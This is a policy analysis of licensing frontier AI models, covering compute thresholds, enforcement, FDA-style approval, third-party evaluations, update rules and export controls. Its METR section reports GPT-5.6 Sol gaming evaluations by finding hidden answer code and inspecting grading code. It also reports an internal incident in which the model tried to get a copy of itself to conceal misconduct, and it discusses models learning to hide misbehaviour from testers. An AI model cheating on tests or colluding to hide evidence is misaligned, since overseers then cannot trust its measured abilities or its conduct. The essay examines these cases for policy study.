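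Other evidence suggests that small developers benefit less from better methods than large ones do. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the gains came from a few changes that work best at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20 in ten years, less than hardware improved over the same period. At 10²³ FLOP, roughly the size of Falcon's run, Ho calculates a gain of about 2.2 times a year from the same research. At that rate, the compute needed would take almost six years to fall 100-fold. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress.

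Small developers would also rarely discover the big improvements themselves. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Others can use those advances once someone publishes them, but the leading companies publish less than they did. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023.

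The table shows how long a 100-fold fall would take at several rates. Its last column also accounts for cheaper hardware, assuming that the computing power a dollar buys still doubles every two years. That column is relevant if money is what limits unlicensed developers, and the column before it is relevant if officials measure the compute itself.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until the compute falls 100-fold | Years until the cost falls 100-fold |
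|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's range | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 times | Older estimates for language models | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 times | An illustrative middle value | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 50 times | High end of Ho's range | 1.2 | 1.1 |

"A few years" was a fair estimate in 2023, although Kapoor and Narayanan's own example pointed to a longer delay. If Ho's best guess is right, the estimate now looks slightly too favourable to licensing.

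### Detecting the largest runs

Supporters of licensing can use the same arithmetic in reply, because a frontier run is very hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP lasting 60 days would need more than 60,000 of the A100 chips that trained Falcon, even if they all ran at full speed throughout. Newer chips are several times faster, but a developer would still need thousands of them, plus power and cooling.

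Few organisations have such equipment. Five large cloud and internet companies owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The same page describes Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI data centres. Its site in Abilene, Texas, already had 0.3 gigawatts in operation, six more American sites were under construction, and the whole project should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. A regulator looking for frontier training in the United States could start by asking a few companies who their largest customers were. The companies would hardly need new surveillance to answer, since they already bill those customers for computing time.

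Spending has also grown. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Publications*. Much of that pays for serving customers rather than training models, but it shows how large a frontier company's operations have become.

Finding a developer does not guarantee that it will obey, however. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials, whose sponsors must by law report results to a federal database. The government knew who the sponsors were, and they could be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. Almost 55% of the trials in the sample still broke the rules, and the responsible agencies had avoided punishing anyone. An AI authority would have far fewer developers to pursue, which should make enforcement easier, but it would still need officials willing to act against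 some of the country's most valuable companies.

Guha and colleagues also consider rules that would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do. They warn that such checks could become harder to use as models need less compute. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point, which is correct for any fixed level of capability. The checks will gradually stop detecting attempts to match an older model, though they can still detect new frontier training runs as long as those remain large.

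Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former US under secretary of energy for science, argued in *Regulating AI Development* (June 2026) that no government can verify who is developing advanced AI. Nuclear weapons programmes need enrichment plants and reactors that satellites can photograph, and rare materials that inspectors can count. Even a biological weapons programme may order suspicious DNA sequences or need large trials. In his view, AI development leaves no comparable trace. The chips have many ordinary uses, anyone can copy model weights in seconds, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks the same as running a weather forecast.

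Koonin's example suits his purpose but describes a fairly small run. If its developer used as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the training would take 6 × 70 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the European threshold for systemic risk and about a fifteenth of the American thresholds. The company that rents out the cluster can also tell training from weather forecasting more easily than a satellite can, because it knows the customer's name, how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and can ask what they are for. Koonin is right about modest runs and about countries that refuse inspections, but he is less persuasive about the handful of enormous sites where American companies train their best models.

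He also compares AI companies with banks. A bank accepts supervision because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its models. The threat to publish is serious because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Moving would be harder for a frontier company, which would need to find similar computing capacity elsewhere and would presumably still want American customers.

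Koonin still sees a use for domestic oversight. He would require frontier companies in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to these records. He prefers this to approval before release, because approval implies that the government can stop something. He thinks the government can make companies in its own territory more accountable but cannot control what the rest of the world develops.

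### Developers in other countries

In their 2024 article, Guha and colleagues also expect unlicensed AI to be especially hard to prevent outside the United States, though they note that people break other licensing rules too, for instance by flying aircraft or using pesticides without permission. They mainly compare licensing with export controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as facial recognition. Software proved so hard to track across borders that governments turned to controlling the hardware it runs on, and chip companies then designed products to fall outside the rules.

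This is a poor record for controlling software, and it explains why supporters of licensing concentrate on compute. Chips are physical objects made by a few companies, and governments can restrict who buys them. Such restrictions may limit how many countries can build frontier clusters, but they are no use against a small group that already owns a few chips.

Koonin expects foreign governments to accept limits on AI while they are easy to keep and to break them once they become a burden. Outsiders could check whether a democracy was complying, but they could not be sure about an authoritarian state with a secret research programme. Binding limits would then restrain the countries that kept their promises. His examples include nuclear non-proliferation, which slowed the spread of weapons but did not prevent it, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which some signatories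 violated. A domestic licensing law doesn't require a treaty, but without one it does not reach secret programmes abroad.

Chinese companies are already close behind. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B at the end of 2024 with about a twelfth of the training compute, and Chinese developers have published the weights of many strong models since. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models released since January had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The difference was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

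These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

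A lag measured in months also doesn't show how far the frontier has moved in the meantime. In June 2026 an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on an index kept by the company Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months before, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An attacker could have had GPT-5.4's abilities within months, but would still have had to wait for the latest ones.

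Four months is far shorter than any delay in the table because the table estimates how long a developer with a hundredth of the resources would take to catch up without help. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, better methods reduce the resources needed by a factor of only about 2.2 in four months. The companies that publish leading open models must therefore have resources within a few times those of the frontier companies, or learn a great deal from the frontier companies' models. They are mostly established businesses that release their work openly, so a licensing authority could easily find them. But it could do little about those in China, whose models anyone can download once they are released.

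This is stronger evidence against licensing than Kapoor and Narayanan had in 2023. They worried about people hiding small training runs, but a more immediate problem is large foreign companies that train openly and release their models for free. If an American licence delayed a release by four months, an equally capable Chinese model might come out first. Some of these companies may depend on learning from American models after release, in which case a delay would slow them down too. The lag figures do not show how often that happens.

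Kapoor and Narayanan have since lowered their estimate of the gap between frontier and widely available capabilities. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they put it at "at most a few months, not years". They describe American controls on chip exports as a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree, but think they are much less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. To prevent that spread, they argue, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones, through licences that gave it continuing authority over releases. They ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop, since each advance in capability would bring demands for more.

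### The moving frontier

Both the table and the open-weight lag concern capabilities that already exist. Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs affect the frontier too, and they use a small model to show why. If a developer invests i dollars in compute, the performance p of its model is

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

Here fₕ converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while fₐ converts operations into performance and improves with better methods. When either improves, a developer can reach last year's performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer who spends the same amount gets a better model, which they call the performance effect.

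Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual developer. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches some dangerous capability first. The medium-sized company reaches it later and the individual later still, but by then the large company has moved on to something more powerful. In practice the leaders also raise their spending, which widens their lead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", because those companies will usually encounter new dangers first.

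In her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability. A government can track how fast AI is advancing by watching the largest and most expensive systems at any given time. But to stop anyone from using AI to engineer smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which becomes cheaper every year. Toner compares this to controlling uranium if a bomb needed less of it each year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

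Much of the enforcement argument therefore doesn't apply to a law that supervises only the frontier. If the legal threshold rises with the largest training runs, officials can keep watching a small number of very large sites and need not lower the reporting level every year. However, older capabilities, including dangerous ones, fall outside the law as they become cheap. Many supporters of licensing in 2023 were worried about weapons and cyberattacks, and those dangers remain when a more advanced model comes out.

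Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but make an exception for specialised tools in biology. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of the lower threshold that President Biden's order set for biological models. No practical system of compute monitoring would pick out a training run of that size.

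### Using the delay

A temporary delay can still be useful if people use it to prepare. Toner calls the period between the first clear warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen the buffer by slowing the capability's spread or forecasting the capability earlier. During the buffer, companies could use the best models to build defensive software, and power grid and hospital operators could strengthen their systems. Toner suggests preparing for biological attacks with better screening of DNA orders, stocks of protective equipment, disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many strains.

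She supports short delays for this purpose but rejects indefinite restriction, which she thinks would be ineffective and harmful to freedom. Kapoor and Narayanan hold a similar view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that testing models before deployment could, if done well, give defenders more time, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they want most of the effort to go into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. They warn that if governments relied on non-proliferation instead, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could leave everyone unprepared.

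Pilz and colleagues add that the leading companies could use their more advanced models for defence, for instance to find software vulnerabilities before people with weaker models can exploit them. This might not work in biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design. Toner warns that her strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly, or if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

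A few months is enough for some defences but not for others. A software company that learns of a new kind of attack six months early can fix its most important products. Six months is too short to replace the old computer systems in thousands of hospitals, or to develop a universal flu vaccine. For these projects, an early forecast is more useful than a delay in release, because the work can begin before any model has the dangerous capability. Regular reports from frontier companies on what they are training and on their test results would help with forecasting, and a government can require such reports without requiring a licence.

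## Testing a model and approving its updates

When a developer applies for a licence, officials have to decide whether its model is safe enough to release, and decide again after the developer changes it. Guha and colleagues argued that it is exceptionally hard to set a pass mark for a model with no fixed task, that officials would have to specify when a developer must apply again because updates are frequent, and that the government would struggle to hire people who could do the work.

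### A pass mark for a model with no fixed task

Guha and colleagues compare model tests with crash tests. Engineers design crash tests to resemble common road accidents, so the results are a fair guide to how well a car protects people. Tests become less useful the less they resemble real conditions. For example, many crash-test dummies were modeled on the male body, which could explain why men and women are not equally safe in real crashes.

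Testers have no standard set of accidents to reproduce for a foundation model, because customers find many uses for it that its developer did not foresee. Researchers call such models "taskless", and Guha and colleagues ask how a regulator could write a standard for a technology that was not built for a particular application. Much AI research is still about finding where these models work well and where they fail. An agency would often have to set its criteria, including those for revoking a licence, before that research was finished.

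This argument is persuasive against a licence that certifies a model as accurate or fair in general. A model may be good enough to draft emails but not to read X-rays, and no single score covers both. It is weaker against a licence that deals with a few extreme dangers. An agency could leave most uses to other laws and test only for dangers such as whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen or can break into a company's network on its own. The agency would still have to choose the dangers, find tests that predict them, and decide how much ability is too much.

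### What the FDA's approval system depends on

The FDA already licenses medical devices that use AI. According to Guha and colleagues, it approved the first in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. Yearly approvals more than tripled between 2018 and 2023. An agency can therefore examine many AI products, and Guha and colleagues accept that the FDA has gained experience relevant to a wider licensing regime.

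Critics doubt that the methods used to approve medical AI would suit frontier models. Most medical AI has a narrow purpose. If a device looks for tumours in scans, officials can try it on scans from patients whose diagnosis doctors already know. Even these devices are hard to approve once and for all, because their performance can fall over time or when a hospital uses them on a different group of patients.

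*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines the comparison in more detail. Carpenter is a Harvard professor who has written a long history of the FDA's power over drugs. He and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. The power to refuse improves the testing because a firm that needs approval has to test in the way the agency wants. It also usually tests more than it would by choice, since the agency is harder to satisfy than the firm's own managers. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company needs the agency's goodwill for the next one. Frontier AI companies replace their best models every few months, so they would probably have the same incentive.

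This system works for drugs because officials can identify the product and its maker and observe the trials. They also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and doctors have long been able to measure the damage. Large trials show how often it occurs. Doctors and insurers add to the agency's power because a company would struggle to sell an unapproved drug through them.

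AI models fit this pattern badly. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but customers can fine-tune an AI model or build it into software that gives it new abilities. It is then unclear whether they have made a new product and whether the original's test results still apply. Officials may also be unable to put a probability on the harms they fear, and there may be harms nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during tests than in use.

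Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish their tests after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the new drugs it approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI agency could expect similar results if it were under pressure to approve a model quickly, on condition that the developer test it further after release.

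They think the two greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they say explicitly that they have not shown approval regulation to be impossible. Drug regulation did not begin with all the right conditions either. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not veto new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962. Over those decades, researchers improved pharmacology and the design of clinical trials.

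Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop in the same way. Registration and incident reports would show which harms occur, while researchers and government institutes developed common tests. Regulators might eventually find an equivalent of surrogate endpoints in drug research, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about, such as tumour growth in place of patient survival. An AI agency would need such measurements because it can't wait for catastrophes to learn which models cause them.

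Guha and colleagues also suggest that regulators practise before requiring licences, by running "sandboxes" in which companies try out new products under official supervision. The two teams are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and disagree mostly about how likely the practice is to lead to a workable licence. The weakness of both plans is that they take time. Drug approval took most of a century to reach its present form, and Carpenter and Ezell admit that gradual learning is a poor method if the first serious accident is hard to recover from.

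### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Developers have since written criteria of their own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. In its second version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level. In early August, it had said only that it could not rule this out.

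Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

These criteria answer part of the Stanford argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic can describe a dangerous ability without knowing what every customer will do with the model. But they have not produced a pass mark like the ones in crash tests. The company that wants to sell the model currently decides what counts as "many" systems or "significant" help. A model that reaches a threshold also does not necessarily fail. OpenAI released Astra but limited access to its full cyber abilities to a small group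 of testers, as Axios reported in September 2026.

Anthropic promised in 2023 not to deploy models that showed a potential for catastrophic misuse, and suggested that outside auditors might have to verify its tests as models became more dangerous. Guha and colleagues wrote that if a government made these promises compulsory, the result could easily become a licensing regime with audits. Such a regime would also need an official who could overrule the company's judgement, and test results clear enough to support a refusal.

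### Measuring GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how unclear the results can be. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR first works out how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

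OpenAI gave METR access to Sol and to the reasoning it writes out as it works, and answered a questionnaire about risks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol found hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed how METR would mark the final version.

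METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical rule that refuses a licence to any model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
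| As success | Over 270 hours | – | Fail |

The lowest estimate would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the cheating removes all data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

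A licensing officer could adopt METR's usual practice and count cheating as failure. The rule would be clear, and Sol would pass, but a model would look less capable the more it cheated, so a developer could benefit from a model that breaks rules. Counting cheating as success could overstate a model's ability, since a model that finds the answer key may be unable to do the task. If the officer is worried about hacking, the cheating may be the most informative part of the test, because a model that finds and exploits a hole in the test environment has shown some of the skill that the licence is supposed to control.

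The officer might not need to choose. If the limit were four hours, Sol would fail under all three methods, and even the lower ends of the two intervals would be above the limit. Rough measurements are good enough for models far above or below a limit but much less useful for models near it. A legislature that wanted to license only the most dangerous models would presumably set the limit near the best models of the day.

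Without a reliable number, METR considered Sol's results on other tests and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. An officer could reason the same way, but would be relying partly on the applicant's figures, because the other test results came from OpenAI. The officer would also need enough expertise to defend a judgement against the company's specialists if they disagreed.

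The cheating also raises the question of whether an agency should count bad behaviour against an application. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including one kind in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported them. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. If an agency refused licences to models that visibly misbehaved, developers would have a reason to train the visible behaviour away, or to stop looking for it. METR thinks a test before release cannot settle whether a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

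METR also had less independence than a licensing authority would need. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, although METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and didn't change its conclusions. METR warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A licensing law could fix this more easily than the measurement problem, by giving testers the right to see the model and publish their findings.

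Cheating also happens on tests other than METR's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre, has written about it on the website of its parent agency, NIST. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a different problem at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The longest of AISI's hacking tasks takes a human expert only 12 hours, and just six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well when AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

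That limit is 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones, and says this makes the models look weaker than they are. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A licensing test would need a similar limit, and a model could pass under it yet become dangerous when a criminal group paid for more computing. Crash tests don't have this problem, because spending more on running a car doesn't make it more dangerous to its passengers.

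This evidence supports Guha and colleagues' view that a numerical pass mark is difficult to set, though for a reason they did not stress. METR and AISI both chose specific abilities and wrote tests for them, so the lack of a fixed task did not stop them. They had trouble because the models exploited the tests or became too good for them. AISI is preparing harder tests. A licensing agency would have to reset its pass mark each time it replaced a test, and applicants would want to know the new mark in advance.

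### When an update needs a new licence

Developers update models to correct faults and keep up with changes in the world, but an update can also make a model easier to misuse or more vulnerable to attack. Guha and colleagues point out that this matters more for licensing than for other kinds of regulation, because a licence covers what the agency has examined. If every correction needed fresh approval, developers would leave faults in place while they waited, but without any approval of updates, a company could obtain a licence for a low-risk model and then make it more dangerous.

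The FDA has begun to deal with this problem through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes certain future changes in its first application, and the FDA's approval covers them. The plans allow limited updates over time, but not, for example, a switch to a different group of patients. Guha and colleagues see the plans as an early trial of how to license AI that changes. They also doubt that the amount of flexibility that suits a medical device would suit a self-driving car, let alone a frontier model.

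AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show why advance approval would be harder for a general-purpose model. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network by an attacker who is already inside it. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs when AISI first tested it in April 2026. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs. AISI concluded that capability can jump notably without a new model release.

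The rise from three to six is weak evidence by itself. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty runs, the newer version would have had six or more about 18% of the time. The result for "Cooling Tower" and stronger scores elsewhere make a real improvement more likely. By the usual statistical conventions, an agency would need about forty runs of each version to distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for a single run, so testing every update this thoroughly would be expensive. Carpenter and Ezell had this kind of difference in mind when they contrasted AI with the large samples of drug trials.

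These simulations also don't show what a model would do to a real company. AISI notes that its networks have no active defenders, lack common security tools, and don't penalize the model for setting off an alarm. OpenAI's Critical level concerns well-defended systems, so neither version's score would show whether Mythos Preview was at a comparable level.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take another approach to updates. Their "one-third" rule applies only when another company modifies the model. That company normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with legal duties of its own, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission describes this threshold as an indicative criterion for identifying a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities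 or risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

One third of a model's original training compute can be a lot. For example, another company would have to use almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 405B before the rule applied, nearly four times what DeepSeek needed to train DeepSeek-V3 from scratch. If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

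The European Commission expects few companies to reach this threshold at present. In its answers to common questions, it presents that as an advantage, because most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. However, the threshold misses a good deal as a test of danger, because fine-tuning usually takes so little compute that a company could make a model much more capable and remain far below one third.

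A different rule covers the original developer. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the main pre-training run, including after release, as part of the life of the same model. On this reading, both versions of Mythos Preview are one model if they came from the same run, however much their hacking abilities differ. The developer must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model exists, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions.

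This definition is sensible for the EU because its law doesn't make a company wait for permission to release a model. The duty to assess risks continues, so nobody has to say when an updated model becomes a new one. Under a licensing law, the same definition would let one approval cover every later version that a developer built from the same pre-training run. That approval could cover several quite different products, since companies now put much more of their effort into the later stages of training.

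A licensing agency would do better to use test results to decide when an updated model needs a new application. It could approve routine corrections in advance, as the FDA does, and require the developer to repeat certain tests after larger changes. If the scores rose by more than an agreed amount, the developer would have to apply again. This would catch a jump like the one in Mythos Preview, which a compute rule might miss. But it would make the agency even more dependent on tests that models can exploit, and on developers' willingness to run them properly.

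### Staff, money and time

Guha and colleagues thought the government would struggle to hire and keep technical experts. A licensing agency would need them to write criteria, examine applications, look for violations and decide when to withdraw a licence. Renewals would add to the work. A new agency might also duplicate the knowledge of existing ones, since the FDA already understands AI in medicine better than a general AI regulator would.

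Bank supervision shows how large the task can become. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners and receive hundreds or thousands of indicators about each large bank every quarter. There are far fewer frontier AI companies than banks, so an AI agency could be much smaller. But it would start without the standard accounts and reporting departments that make banks easier to inspect.

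CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to such an agency. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and considers this too little for the centre's existing work. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a less reliable blog post from the company Granted AI, gives $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, unchanged from the previous two. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending $15 million on computing about every three and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

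Some officials agree that CAISI needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a House hearing in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit" from them (FedScoop, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who questioned him, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That would be a large increase for CAISI but a small part of federal spending, so the shortage is a political choice that Congress could reverse fairly quickly.

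The centre's weak political position may be harder to correct. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Budd asked two senior officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing the results of its frontier model tests (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes officials competing for control of AI policy, and argues that a firm legal basis would protect the centre from political influence and help it attract staff. An expert who could earn far more at an AI company has little reason to join an agency that the next administration may close.

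Britain's AISI gives a better idea of what a well-supported institute can do. In about its first two years, it studied more than 30 frontier systems, or around 15 a year, covering chemistry and biology as well as hacking. An agency with similar capacity could nearly keep up with the new models forecast above 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026, but would need to more than double its output by 2028. Testing important updates too would require still more capacity. AISI's work is easier than licensing in one respect, because it doesn't have to give every applicant a decision by a deadline.

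A licensing agency would also have to be quick. The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had cut the median for standard applications to 10.1 months, though researchers quoted by Guha and colleagues suspected that it did this partly by accepting weaker evidence. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would more than quadruple during a 10-month review, and the developer would probably have a much better model ready by the time the agency approved the first one.

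Officials could save time by testing early versions of a model during development. AISI already receives some models before release. But the version officials test may differ from the one customers get, as the two results for Mythos Preview show, so the agency would have to repeat at least some tests just before release.

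## Granting, suspending and blocking models in practice

No government has adopted the regime that OpenAI and Microsoft proposed in 2023. But China makes companies wait for official consent before they launch public AI services, and the United States has twice turned to export licences to control advanced models. In these cases officials had to decide who could release what, on what grounds and how quickly.

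### China's filing system

China has had something close to a licence since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect. Before offering the public a service capable of influencing public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The law calls this a filing, but in practice the company waits for the regulator to accept it and add the service to a public list.

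Baidu, one of the first companies approved, opened its chatbot to the public at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the rules began. Later applicants have generally had to allow several months for approval. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. An app that only connects to a model the regulator has already accepted goes through a simpler local registration.

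A technical standard from February 2024 sets much of what a model must do to pass. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, ranging from inciting the overthrow of the state to discrimination and breach of copyright. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a list it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those sampled from a list it should answer.

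Guha and colleagues doubted that a regulator could set a pass mark for a model with no fixed task. China has one because it tests whether a model's answers are lawful and politically acceptable, which is much narrower than testing safety in general. A model could pass easily and still be good at breaking into computer networks. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a state can process hundreds of applications, but not that it can judge the dangers that worried Altman and Anderljung.

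The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they exclude research, in-house use and services sold only abroad. They also regulate services rather than model weights. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on someone else's open weights needs a filing, and under the 2024 standard it should use a model that the regulator has already accepted. Someone in another country who downloads the same weights needs no filing or approval from Chinese authorities.

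### The 2025 rule on model weights

The United States first tried to license models themselves in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted those with open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, which partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about chasing ever smaller training runs. By exempting open models, the government also conceded that it could not contain anything developers had already published.

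The rule was never tested in practice. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Department of Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the outcome as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Few companies, if any, would have needed a licence at first, since no known model had crossed the threshold when the rule came out.

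The rule also covered only weights that left the country. A foreign customer who uses an American model over the internet never receives the weights, so the rule would not have affected most of what AI companies sell. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further.

### The June 2026 suspension

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at first gave it to only about 50 organisations. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

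At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce. According to News Times (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg, Lutnick required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The export restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide.

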